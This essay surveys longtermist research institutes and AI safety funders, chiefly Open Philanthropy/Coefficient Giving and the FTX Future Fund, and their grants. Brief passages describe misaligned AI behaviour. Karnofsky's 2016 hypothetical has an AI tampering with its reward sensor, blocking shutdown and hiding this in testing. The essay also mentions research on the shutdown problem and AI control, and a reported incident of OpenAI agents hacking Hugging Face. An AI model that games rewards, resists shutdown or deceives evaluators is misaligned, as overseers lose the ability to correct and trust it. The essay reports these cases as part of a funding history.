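# Longtermism's institutions and funders: Open Philanthropy, the Global Priorities Institute and the FTX Future Fund

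## The institutions and the donors who paid for them

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. It developed within effective altruism (EA), the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Longtermists argue that if humanity survives, far more people could live after us than are alive today. An event that ended humanity or fixed it on a bad course would prevent those lives or make them worse, so even a small cut in its probability may be worth a great deal. The effects of most donations fade, so longtermists looked for the few dangers whose effects would be permanent, and many put advanced AI at or near the top. AI safety also looked short of money. Coefficient Giving (2025), the grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November of that year, argues that AI companies collect the rewards of more capable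 systems at once, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall largely on other people. On that view, companies will spend too little on safety, leaving a gap for philanthropy to fill.

A few organisations turned these ideas into research posts and grants. The Global Priorities Institute worked on the philosophy and economics, the Forethought Foundation encouraged other academics to do the same, and Longview Philanthropy advised rich donors. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest, partly funded all three. The FTX Future Fund, which the crypto exchange FTX financed, operated for nine months in 2022.

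### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research centre at the University of Oxford for philosophers, economists and, later, psychologists. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who had already helped to start several effective altruist charities, cofounded it, and the philosopher Hilary Greaves was its founding director. The history on GPI's website gives 2018 as the founding year, while MacAskill gives 2017 in *Nonprofits*. GPI aimed to study unresolved questions that matter to anyone trying to do the most good from an impartial point of view, and to persuade other academics to work on them.

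GPI put much of its effort into persuading academics. Over seven years it held 20 workshops and two memorial lecture series, ran a summer fellowship for early-career researchers, and trained young economists who went on to universities such as Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics. Its researchers published in well-known philosophy journals, including *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. Its long publication list also includes papers by affiliates at other universities, some of whom would presumably have written them anyway.

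The best-known paper on the list is *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, in which Greaves and MacAskill defend a more demanding claim than longtermism as defined above. They argue that the most important thing about our actions is their effect on the far future. The argument assumes that the expected number of future people is vast, and that some things we can do now predictably affect how those people's lives go, or whether they live at all. If both assumptions hold, a tiny change in the odds of a good future outweighs large benefits to people alive today.

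David Thorstad, who was also on GPI's staff, became one of the sharpest critics of that reasoning. His *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) challenges the common longtermist view that humanity faces a high risk of extinction and that reducing this risk has astronomical value. If each century of human life is worth *v* and carries the same risk *r* of ending humanity, the expected value of the whole future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. A donor who cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, leaving later centuries as dangerous as before, raises that expected value by *f* × *v*, which can never exceed the value of a single century. The gain is limited because people who survive this century still face the same risk in each later one. It becomes astronomical only if risk falls steeply after the present period and stays low for a very long time, and Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect this. In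 *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), he argues that published estimates also go wrong by neglecting this kind of background risk.

Thorstad's model does not weaken the case for preventing a catastrophe that would kill people now living. It does give reason to doubt the step from "this risk is high" to "nothing else compares", and a funder who relies on that step needs to explain why we should expect the danger to pass. GPI also deserves credit for employing Thorstad while he wrote this. He, Greaves and Jacob Barrett later edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which contains the Greaves and MacAskill paper and a chapter whose title denies that reducing extinction risk is uniquely cost-effective in standard population models.

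GPI took up AI later than the donors did. When the economist Eva Vivalt succeeded Greaves as director, she said in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was still looking into whether the existing teams had anything useful to add on AI. Her priority was decision-making under uncertainty. She had spent years compiling studies of well-researched programmes such as malaria nets and cash transfers, and had found that results varied a great deal from place to place. She reasoned that areas with less evidence must be harder still. By the time GPI closed, it had produced a substantial body of work on AI. Elliott Thornley wrote on the "shutdown problem", which asks how to design a capable artificial agent that will neither resist being switched off nor seek it. Thorstad argued against the hypothesis that self-improving AI would bring a sudden explosion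 of intelligence. Others worked on whether AI systems could have morally significant interests, and on the trade-off between economic growth from AI and existential risk.

Open Philanthropy gave the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) a grant in August 2022. It then recommended £2,065,000 (about $2.5 million) for operating costs in what appears to be its February 2023 grant. A later pair of grants came to £2,395,000 (about $3.1 million), by Open Philanthropy's figures. GPI had other funders too, so these sums are a minimum for its income, not its whole budget.

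GPI closed at the end of July 2025 without giving a reason. In *barkbellowroar's quick takes* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, a pseudonymous contributor expressed surprise that nobody had brought up the closure, given how much GPI had done to make effective altruism a legitimate academic subject. Nobody who replied offered an explanation. The Future of Humanity Institute, an older Oxford centre that shut in April 2024, said in a statement that appears in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* that the Faculty of Philosophy had decided not to renew the contracts of its remaining staff. That is not evidence about GPI, which was a separate institute.

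### The Forethought Foundation and its successor

MacAskill also directed the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, which promoted academic work on how to use scarce resources to improve the world. It was particularly interested in the idea that our actions matter most for their influence on the very long run. According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Forethought Foundation*, MacAskill founded it in 2018 as part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity he had also cofounded, and it worked closely with GPI. One biography on his own site gives the founding year as 2016, but his list of nonprofits also gives 2018. The Foundation ran fellowships for scholars, whereas GPI employed researchers at Oxford. Open Philanthropy's *Forethought Foundation Global Priorities Research* records one small grant to the Foundation, of £278,488 (about $349,000).

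The Foundation wound down in 2024. The present Forethought, a research group on the transition to superintelligent AI, began in the middle of that year and took over some of the Foundation's legal and administrative structure. MacAskill cofounded it with Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. Despite the name, it is a new project. The Foundation studied how to set priorities in general, while Forethought expects that AI may compress a century of technological progress into a few years and studies how society should prepare. At its launch it had enough money to last until about March 2026, from two wealthy donors whom it did not name, and it wanted another $1–2 million, partly to rely less on so few donors. It was still publishing in the spring of 2026. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists articles by him up to late April, on topics including the character of AI systems and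 practical preparations for artificial general intelligence.

### Longview Philanthropy

Natalie Cargill founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018 to help rich people give. Longview Philanthropy's *About* lists Simran Dhaliwal as chief executive and describes two grantmaking programmes, on AI and on nuclear weapons policy. For donors who give more than $1 million a year, Longview's staff explain the risks, introduce experts and other philanthropists, recommend grants, check the recipients, handle the paperwork and report on what the money achieved. This service is free. In early 2025 Longview added a lighter version for people who want to give over $100,000 a year to AI safety and already accept the case for it.

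Longview tells prospective donors that, for some projects, a dollar from them can be several times as valuable as another dollar from an existing funder. Some of these projects are ones that the largest donors will not fund in full, some can take money only from donors of a certain nationality or background, and some would be safer with several backers than with one. The argument is sound for such projects, but Longview has an interest in believing it because its purpose is to bring in new donors.

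Donors can also let Longview choose grants for them by paying into one of its funds. Its main fund for AI is the private Frontier AI Fund, which raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. A separate private fund covers "digital sentience", the question of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Small donors can use the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF), which is open to anyone. In November 2025, Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reported that Longview had directed over $50 million that year through all its funds and its advice. Longview then had six grantmakers working on AI and expected to grow in 2026.

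Longview takes no donations from frontier AI companies, their founders or board members, or foundations that those people control. The published rule does not mention ordinary employees, and it does not stop Longview from relying on other grantmakers. The EA Forum profile *Longview Philanthropy* lists Open Philanthropy first among the funders of Longview's running costs, along with individuals such as Martin and Tom Crowley and Justin Rockefeller. Open Philanthropy's grants database lists ten grants to Longview totalling about $22.3 million, including a general support grant of nearly $16 million in October 2024.

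### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy began inside GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence behind them and recommend them to the public. Karnofsky (2017) writes in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that GiveWell set up GiveWell Labs in 2011 to consider any giving opportunity in any field. GiveWell partnered with Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple who gave through their foundation, Good Ventures. Their fortune came from Facebook, which Moskovitz had cofounded. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014.

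Open Philanthropy soon had little in common with the rest of GiveWell. GiveWell served many donors and wanted proof. Open Philanthropy served a few very large ones, looked for causes that were important, neglected and tractable, and accepted debatable judgments if the possible gain was large enough. Karnofsky worried that the more speculative work would damage GiveWell's reputation for caution. On 1 June 2017 Open Philanthropy became independent, as a limited liability company. It gave up some tax advantages for the freedom to recommend investments and, potentially, political contributions as well as charitable grants. Its staff recommended grants, which Good Ventures or another charitable vehicle paid. Tuna and Moskovitz held two of the five seats on Open Philanthropy's first board. They and Open Philanthropy went on supporting GiveWell, but GiveWell capped their share of its operating expenses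 at 20 per cent (GiveWell 2017).

Open Philanthropy has changed the label on its work for the long-term future more than once. In its GiveWell years, it spoke of "global catastrophic risks" (GCRs), meaning risks of worldwide harm, such as an engineered pandemic or loss of control over AI. It later adopted the language of longtermism and was still using it in January 2023, when *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) announced the end of a slowdown in grants. It then returned to the older term, renaming its "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" team "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Longview's Longtermism Fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund at around the same time.

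Some longtermists objected. Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, guessed that worries about public relations lay behind almost all of these changes. Barnes argued that the new label, "global catastrophic risk", covers both a disaster that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everybody, which are very different to a longtermist if the survivors of the first would recover. The label also leaves out longtermist work unrelated to catastrophes, including reform of institutions and the kind of research GPI did. Barnes also thought it somewhat deceptive to recruit people with one reason while holding another.

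Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy answered that public relations was not her main reason. Many of the people doing outreach cared about AI risk or other catastrophes in particular, she wrote, and were using "longtermism" out of habit. She had drafted her argument in the summer of 2022, and a growing belief that powerful AI would come soon had since strengthened it. FTX did not collapse until that November, which suggests that embarrassment over FTX does not explain everything, though Open Philanthropy renamed the team only after the collapse. In other replies, a technical AI safety researcher pointed out that she was not a longtermist at all, and Ian David Moss of the Effective Institutions Project reported that in his group's rough estimates, preventing global catastrophes was hard to beat even counting only the next ten years. If that is right, much of the spending on AI safety can be justified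 even if the philosophical argument that first attracted some of its donors fails.

In October 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed its "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" programme "Navigating Transformative AI" (*AI Program Update*, 2025), though most of the programme's money still went to reducing catastrophic risk. On 18 November the organisation itself became Coefficient Giving. Journalists had mistaken it for part of OpenAI, and applicants had mistaken it for the Open Society Foundations. It also turned each programme into a fund that outside donors can join, and split the capacity building team's work between the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and a Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund. It accepts that outside donors may therefore shift spending away from the balance it would have chosen. It told the forum that its support for effective altruism would not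 change.

### How few donors there were

Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says the organisation was "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history. By November 2025 it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion. Other donors supplied a little over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in the first ten or eleven months of 2025, largely through new funds for lead poisoning and economic growth. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) puts the total since 2014 at about $7 billion, still overwhelmingly the couple's money. The two totals are further apart than ten months of giving would suggest, so they probably count different things. Coefficient is on course to give $2 billion in 2026, half of it a one-off increase for global health charities that GiveWell recommends.

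The same fortune funded the smaller organisations. Open Philanthropy's grants to GPI, the Forethought Foundation and Longview, described above, total at least $28 million. It also gave indirect support through Effective Ventures, the charity formerly called the Centre for Effective Altruism, which passed on part of GPI's money and ran the Forethought Foundation as one of its programmes. barkbellowroar found in Effective Ventures' accounts that Open Philanthropy was the charity's primary funder in the year to June 2022. The FTX Future Fund was briefly a second source of comparable size, before it closed in November 2022. The EA Forum recorded that by July 2022 Longview had received $15 million from the Future Fund and only $500,000 from Open Philanthropy.

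Money from AI companies may now bring in new donors. The seven cofounders of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Longview's rule would require it to refuse their gifts. TNW sees a wider problem, since a fall in the value of AI companies would shrink the budget for scrutinising them. Small donors give far less. In 2025 the Emerging Challenges Fund raised $1.5 million from 2,171 people, about 3 per cent of what Longview directed that year.

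## The case for large, patient grants: Open Philanthropy and AI safety

Because one couple supplied so much of the money, Open Philanthropy's reasons for spending it on AI safety had an unusual influence on the field. Its staff compared causes by three tests, which the chief executive, Alexander Berger, defines in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025). A cause is important if it substantially affects many individuals. It is neglected if it gets little attention relative to its importance, especially from other philanthropists, and tractable if it offers clear opportunities to support progress.

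Holden Karnofsky applied these tests to AI in 2016, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would, within 20 years, become "transformative", meaning that it would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He expected most of the effects to be good. But terrorists or authoritarian governments might misuse such systems, and a system might also cause a catastrophe by accident while pursuing a goal that its designers had specified badly. Karnofsky's example was a system that learns to maximise a reward signal. If it became capable enough, it could tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and stop people from switching the system off, and it might show no sign of this in testing. He doubted that a catastrophic accident was likely, but he thought the possible damage was so large that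 even a modest chance made AI an outlier in importance.

Few people were working on these risks at the time. Most of the organisations working on them had ties to effective altruism and little contact with mainstream AI researchers. The only other large private funder Karnofsky knew of was Elon Musk, who had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory.

Karnofsky admitted that tractability was the weak point. Transformative AI could be more than a century away, in which case research done in 2016 might be useless. He answered that philanthropy is good at steadily supporting a field as it grows. Even if the early research led nowhere, more people with the right technical background would be thinking about the danger when it came closer. This argument for patience explains why much of the early money went to institutions, scholarships and training.

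The case also has to explain why companies and governments would not do the work themselves. Companies' weak incentive to pay for safety is only part of the reason. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger said that governments move slowly and that their new AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. Of companies, he said that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves." Karnofsky had worried in 2016 that well-funded laboratories might cover every useful line of research and make the grants superfluous. The laboratories now do a good deal of safety research, so the case depends more than it once did on Berger's last point, that someone outside the companies has to be able to check their work.

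### Judgement in place of a figure

In global health, Coefficient Giving ranks grants by a numerical score. It halved its minimum score to about 1,000 in July 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). At that score, each dollar does as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A health programme meets this standard if it saves a year of healthy life for every $100 spent. Staff can calculate scores from evidence such as a large trial of the antibiotic azithromycin, in which the drug cut child mortality by about 14 per cent.

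No trial can show how many catastrophes a grant prevents. Coefficient Giving still aims to maximise expected value, weighting each possible result by its probability. Its essay *Hits-Based Giving* counts a grant certain to prevent 500 deaths the same as one with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. A few enormous successes can therefore make up for many failures. The organisation accepts that it cannot calculate expected value precisely and that its guesses are probably too optimistic.

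Funders of AI policy also may not know whether success would do good or harm, a problem that Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants in that area, called "sign uncertainty" in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might prevent an accident, or it might favour development in countries with lower safety standards. Muehlhauser imagines a $1 million grant with a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60 per cent chance of producing almost nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the grant instead has a 25 per cent chance of producing the 100 units and a 15 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 10 units, at $100,000 each. If the staff have then overestimated the chance of benefit and underestimated the chance of harm by just over five percentage points each, the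 grant does more harm than good on average.

Grantmakers therefore look for intermediate goals that should help in many possible futures. Berger and Oehlsen group these in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* as visibility into what AI systems can do, safeguards against the worst outcomes, and the capacity of people and institutions to respond. Staff study an applicant's track record, consider the best and worst plausible results, and forecast the odds of success so that they can check their judgement later. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) tells outside donors that the grants staff recommend to them are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. It gives no absolute figure for the cost-effectiveness of either, so donors have to trust the staff's judgement.

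### The early grants and the OpenAI board seat

Open Philanthropy entered the field in 2015, when it helped fund a call for research proposals from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. Musk was the main funder, and a panel of experts reviewed the applications. Most of the grants that followed were small by later standards. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records $3.75 million over three years for one of the oldest groups in the field. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme for safety researchers. The Alignment Research Center received $265,000 in March 2022, according to Good Ventures.

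OpenAI was the exception, with a recommended grant of $30 million over three years in March 2017. By Ben Hoffman's count in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, that was more than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, visit about once a week and, with one other director, oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI came soon, a laboratory building it would probably have far more influence than any group that only studied the risks.

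Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure was candid, but it exposes a weakness in the decision, because Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers' views to identify OpenAI as one of the two most suitable partners.

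Hoffman argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted the endorsement of a funder known for caring about safety. Other critics say that OpenAI has sped up AI development and so left the world less time to prepare. Karnofsky agrees that faster progress is bad in that respect, other things being equal. In the EA Forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, defenders of the grant reply that OpenAI did not depend on it and that Karnofsky encouraged the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, though they accept that one director's influence is hard to establish.

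OpenAI already existed in 2017, so the grant cannot have created it, but the sum was substantial. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) implies that Musk's gift at OpenAI's launch was about $40 million, only a third more than Open Philanthropy's. Open Philanthropy had said it would judge renewal by whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing risk, or whether its own involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI become one. General accounts of Karnofsky's encouragement are not enough to show the second. The grant was a defensible gamble at the time, but nobody has shown that it made OpenAI safer.

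### From $168 million to over $1 billion a year

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. By September 2026, it expected its commitments for that year to pass $1 billion, including $352 million committed in August alone. These figures, from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means training people and starting organisations. They exclude biosecurity, which received $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 by September. AI policy is not listed in the category, so many grants to think tanks probably fall outside it too.

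Some totals for 2024 are lower because they count fewer kinds of grants. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives $46 million for 2024 and $157 million for 2025, but only for technical AI safety. The public grants database also omits most of the money from donors other than Good Ventures, and Berger warned that it was giving an increasingly inaccurate picture of the organisation's work. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for funders and grant seekers in the field, gives a higher total for Coefficient in 2025, about $400 million across 226 public grants, because it counts two whole funds. These probably include some policy work and some grants unrelated to AI.

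Growth in 2026 was faster than Berger had foreseen. In his March letter he warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because helping new organisations start takes a lot of staff time. Six months later, Coefficient expected to commit almost three times as much as in 2025.

AI safety now rivals global health in Coefficient's budget, though the published totals are not quite consistent. Smith reported in September that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about twice its 2025 total for all causes. In July it had raised the year's allotment for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. Adding over $1 billion for AI and $150 million for biosecurity brings the total above $2 billion, before counting farm animals, housing or scientific research.

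The most likely explanation is that the figures measure different things. The AI total consists of commitments, some of which Coefficient will pay over two or three years. The GiveWell allotment may also take time to spend. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports just over $400 million in grants from all its donors by July and projects a total for the year near or above $1 billion. If the total only just reaches $1 billion and other donors fund part of it, some of Coefficient's $1 billion will be left for 2027. The $2 billion figure may also be too low, since Berger told Smith that Coefficient had already spent more than twice as much as last year.

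### Bigger grants and quicker decisions

Coefficient Giving has changed how it approves grants as well as how much it gives. It says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. More than half of the grants above $20 million it has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Twelve days after first speaking to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, it approved $10 million to help him start an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. In September it launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to start ambitious AI safety organisations, and it particularly hopes to attract people who work at AI companies.

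Coefficient's staff believe that transformative AI may be only a few years away, and they want organisations to be ready for the new donors they expect. In 2016 patience meant supporting a field for decades. The largest grantees still receive money for several years, but Coefficient now decides on grants in weeks.

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant was $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving that started in June 2026 and announced the grant within weeks. Resolution works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is outright and $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. The money will pay for theory and experiments, with AI systems doing part of the reasoning, and for a small budget for grants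 to other researchers. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution had almost no record of its own, so Coefficient was betting on Irving and his plan. Making part of the grant conditional limits the loss if Irving cannot hire, but the conditions do not depend on research results.

Redwood Research had a longer record. It pioneered work on AI control, meaning safety measures that keep working even when an AI system tries to get round them. Coefficient gave it $36 million in November 2025, and in 2026 its grantmakers recommended giving Redwood more than $70 million over the next two years. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse what had happened. Berger has this kind of outside check in mind when he says companies should not regulate themselves.

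Epoch AI publishes data on the progress of AI. Coefficient's staff recommended $68 million for it over three years, enough to roughly triple its capacity. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, apparently the first of three yearly instalments, so two thirds of the $68 million has yet to arrive.

### What the money bought

Berger told Smith that safety infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support." He has an interest in saying so, but it is hard to see who else would have paid. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists $400 million from Coefficient for 2025, compared with $60 million from Longview and $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances. Neither could have replaced Coefficient. Some grantees depend on it less. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*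 (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund alongside Coefficient among the backers of FAR.AI, a research group that could probably survive losing any one of them.

MATS is better evidence for patience. It began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and it reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Some would have done so anyway, since MATS accepts only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants and presumably picks those already most committed. Berger, who tells this story in his 2025 letter, discloses that his wife works at MATS. Even so, $250,000 was a very small sum to help start a programme of that size.

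Patience also had a drawback. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act on the view that more capable AI was making technical safety research more productive, and that by 2025 it was "playing catch-up". It was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been making grants in that area.

The argument that AI safety is neglected gets weaker as its funding grows. In 2025 Coefficient estimated that philanthropists had spent about 20 times as much on climate change ($9–15 billion in 2023) as on AI safety in 2024. The *Bulletin*'s forecasts for 2026 add up to nearly $1.8 billion for AI safety, with some double counting, which would cut the ratio to between five and nine. How much AI safety should get depends on what the next grant would achieve, which this comparison does not measure. Coefficient says that staff time, rather than money, is the main limit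 on its impact, and that it sees more promising projects than people to work on them.

Nobody can measure whether all this has made a catastrophe less likely. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, acknowledged in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that growing the field might be the wrong strategy, but said it at least gave the staff something to track. Coefficient can also point to tools others use, such as Cybench, a Stanford test of AI systems' hacking abilities that evaluators run on new models before release. Open Philanthropy looked for better evidence through case studies of its own impact, described in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, but kept them internal because they drew on frank conversations with grantees. It later started a forecasting programme, partly because other signals of progress against catastrophic risks can be scarce.

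All of this can show that grantees did what they planned and that other people found their work useful, but it cannot be used to measure the most important number in Thorstad's formula, the fraction by which a grant reduces the risk. Sometimes it is unclear whether a grant reduces the risk or increases it. Epoch AI accepts that many of its projects may help to advance AI, and it built FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test for AI models, with OpenAI.

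One dominant funder may also narrow the field's ideas, because researchers who need its money have a reason to learn what it likes. In 2016, Karnofsky worried that his advisers and the effective altruism community formed an "echo chamber". His team asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation and spoke to 25. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, but a few prominent researchers it thought likely to be very sceptical had declined to talk.

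The funder replies that it pays for disagreement. Berger and Oehlsen point to two groups they funded that reached opposing conclusions on whether language models help people make biological weapons. They also gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged their own views on AI risk. Muehlhauser wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that the vast majority of his grants supported people who, as far as he knew, had no sympathy for longtermism. In his 2025 letter, Berger warns his staff against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors".

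This is good evidence that grantees need not share the funder's conclusions, but weaker evidence about which questions get asked, since the same staff still choose which disagreements to fund. Good Ventures also declines to fund some work that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding, and the staff say that some conservative policy groups may not be a good fit for it. Coefficient's remedy is to recruit more donors, and it reports that many of its best grantees want only a minority of their money from any one source. In 2017 Open Philanthropy was reassured that OpenAI had other substantial sources of money, but Coefficient's recent grants have often gone to organisations that rely heavily on it. Resolution began with no other funder, and Coefficient has supplied about 95 per cent of the donations for which Epoch AI lists an amount.

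## The case for fast, delegated grants: the FTX Future Fund and its collapse

Open Philanthropy relied on its own staff to find and investigate grants. The FTX Future Fund wanted to know whether a very small team could give away more money, faster, by letting other people choose many of the grants. *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) said the fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle distribute $1 billion. Its interests ranged from AI and engineered pandemics to economic growth and relations between great powers. It particularly wanted projects that might one day spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

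The fund was part of FTX's philanthropic arm, the FTX Foundation. Most of the Foundation's money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX and had decided at 20 to earn as much as he could and give it all away. His colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made major contributions. Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy, ran the fund with Leopold Aschenbrenner, William MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan, and Avital Balwit joined them by June. Four or five people could not have investigated $1 billion of grants a year in any depth, so the fund had to delegate to get near that upper figure.

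### How regranting worked

The fund's main experiment was regranting, which means giving other people budgets and letting them choose the grants. In *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022), it argued that large funders do not always know about the best opportunities. A specialist may have met a promising student or know of a neglected problem that a prize could help solve. The fund wanted regrantors to start new projects and bring in new people. It was less likely to approve grants to organisations that effective altruist funders already supported, and it preferred regrantors who did not have easy access to money.

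The fund began with about 20 regrantors in late February 2022 and expanded to more than 100 in April, each with a budget of $100,000 to a few million dollars. It set aside over $100 million for a trial of about six months. A regrantor found the project, dealt with the applicant and vouched for the quality of the work. The fund's staff then checked mainly for harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the wider community. They usually replied within 72 hours, and the fund sent the money. It paid regrantors partly by the volume of their grants, which gave them a reason to recommend weak ones, but their pay also depended on quality, including whether the fund later backed the projects they had started.

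In one example from the Future Fund's June 2022 update, a regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a law firm's offer that was about to expire. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker that also supports individuals, took a median of 29 days to respond to applicants, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023). However, the Future Fund's 72 hours began only after a regrantor had looked into the project, so the comparison somewhat overstates how much faster it was.

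The fund did not publish its regrantors' names. Several commenters on the June update thought this wise, since a public list would have brought regrantors a flood of requests, and applicants could have tailored their proposals to a regrantor's tastes. One commenter said that regrantors would start to suspect every new acquaintance of wanting money, but also worried about favouritism and weak accountability, and pointed out that the open call had at least given outsiders another way in. By then the fund had closed the open call and had no plans to repeat it soon, so people who knew no regrantor had little chance of a grant.

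### Where the money went by June 2022

By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, through three channels. One was an open call, which ran for three weeks from 28 February and accepted applications from anyone. In the staff-led channel, the fund's staff found the projects themselves, much as Open Philanthropy's staff did. The averages and percentages below are calculated from the fund's rounded totals, so the AI figures for the three channels add up to slightly more than the overall figure.

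| Channel | Grants | Total | Average grant | To AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | $11 million | 35% |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | $391,000 | $5 million | 19% |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | $5 million | 7% |
| All | 262 | $132 million | $504,000 | $20 million | 15% |

More than half of the money went through the staff-led channel, the least novel of the three. Regranting accounted for less than a quarter, or $31 million, and eleven grants of at least $500,000 made up $23 million of that. The largest was $5 million to Ought for Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model. The typical regrant was far smaller than the average. The fund made 110 regrants of under $50,000, including more than 20 that paid university students to spend a summer on research, mostly in AI safety.

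AI received 76 grants, more than any other area, but less money than effective altruism projects ($34 million) or work on pandemics and recovery from catastrophe ($30 million). Much of the difference came from the staff-led channel, which made only one AI grant but gave $24 million to effective altruism projects, including about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism for conferences, student groups and online resources. Some of that money may have helped AI safety indirectly by bringing people into the field, but the Future Fund was a fairly small direct funder of AI work. Its largest staff-led grant, the $15 million to Longview, was for global priorities research, nuclear weapons policy and other longtermist work.

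### The fund's verdict on each channel

The fund's staff were most excited about regranting. A majority of the regrants went to projects they would not otherwise have known about, and they spent less than half as much time per dollar as on the open call. They estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80 per cent of the grants, by value, even without deferring to the regrantors. This supports the argument about local knowledge only as a way of finding projects, because regrantors and staff mostly agreed on which projects were worth funding.

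By June, more than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had used up their budgets and received more. It was also too early to know whether the new projects would succeed. One commenter suggested that the fund revisit applicants just above and just below its cut-off a few years later, to see how much difference the money had made. The fund planned to review the quality of its regrants in October. It closed in November, so the evidence for its favourite model is largely its own impressions after about four months.

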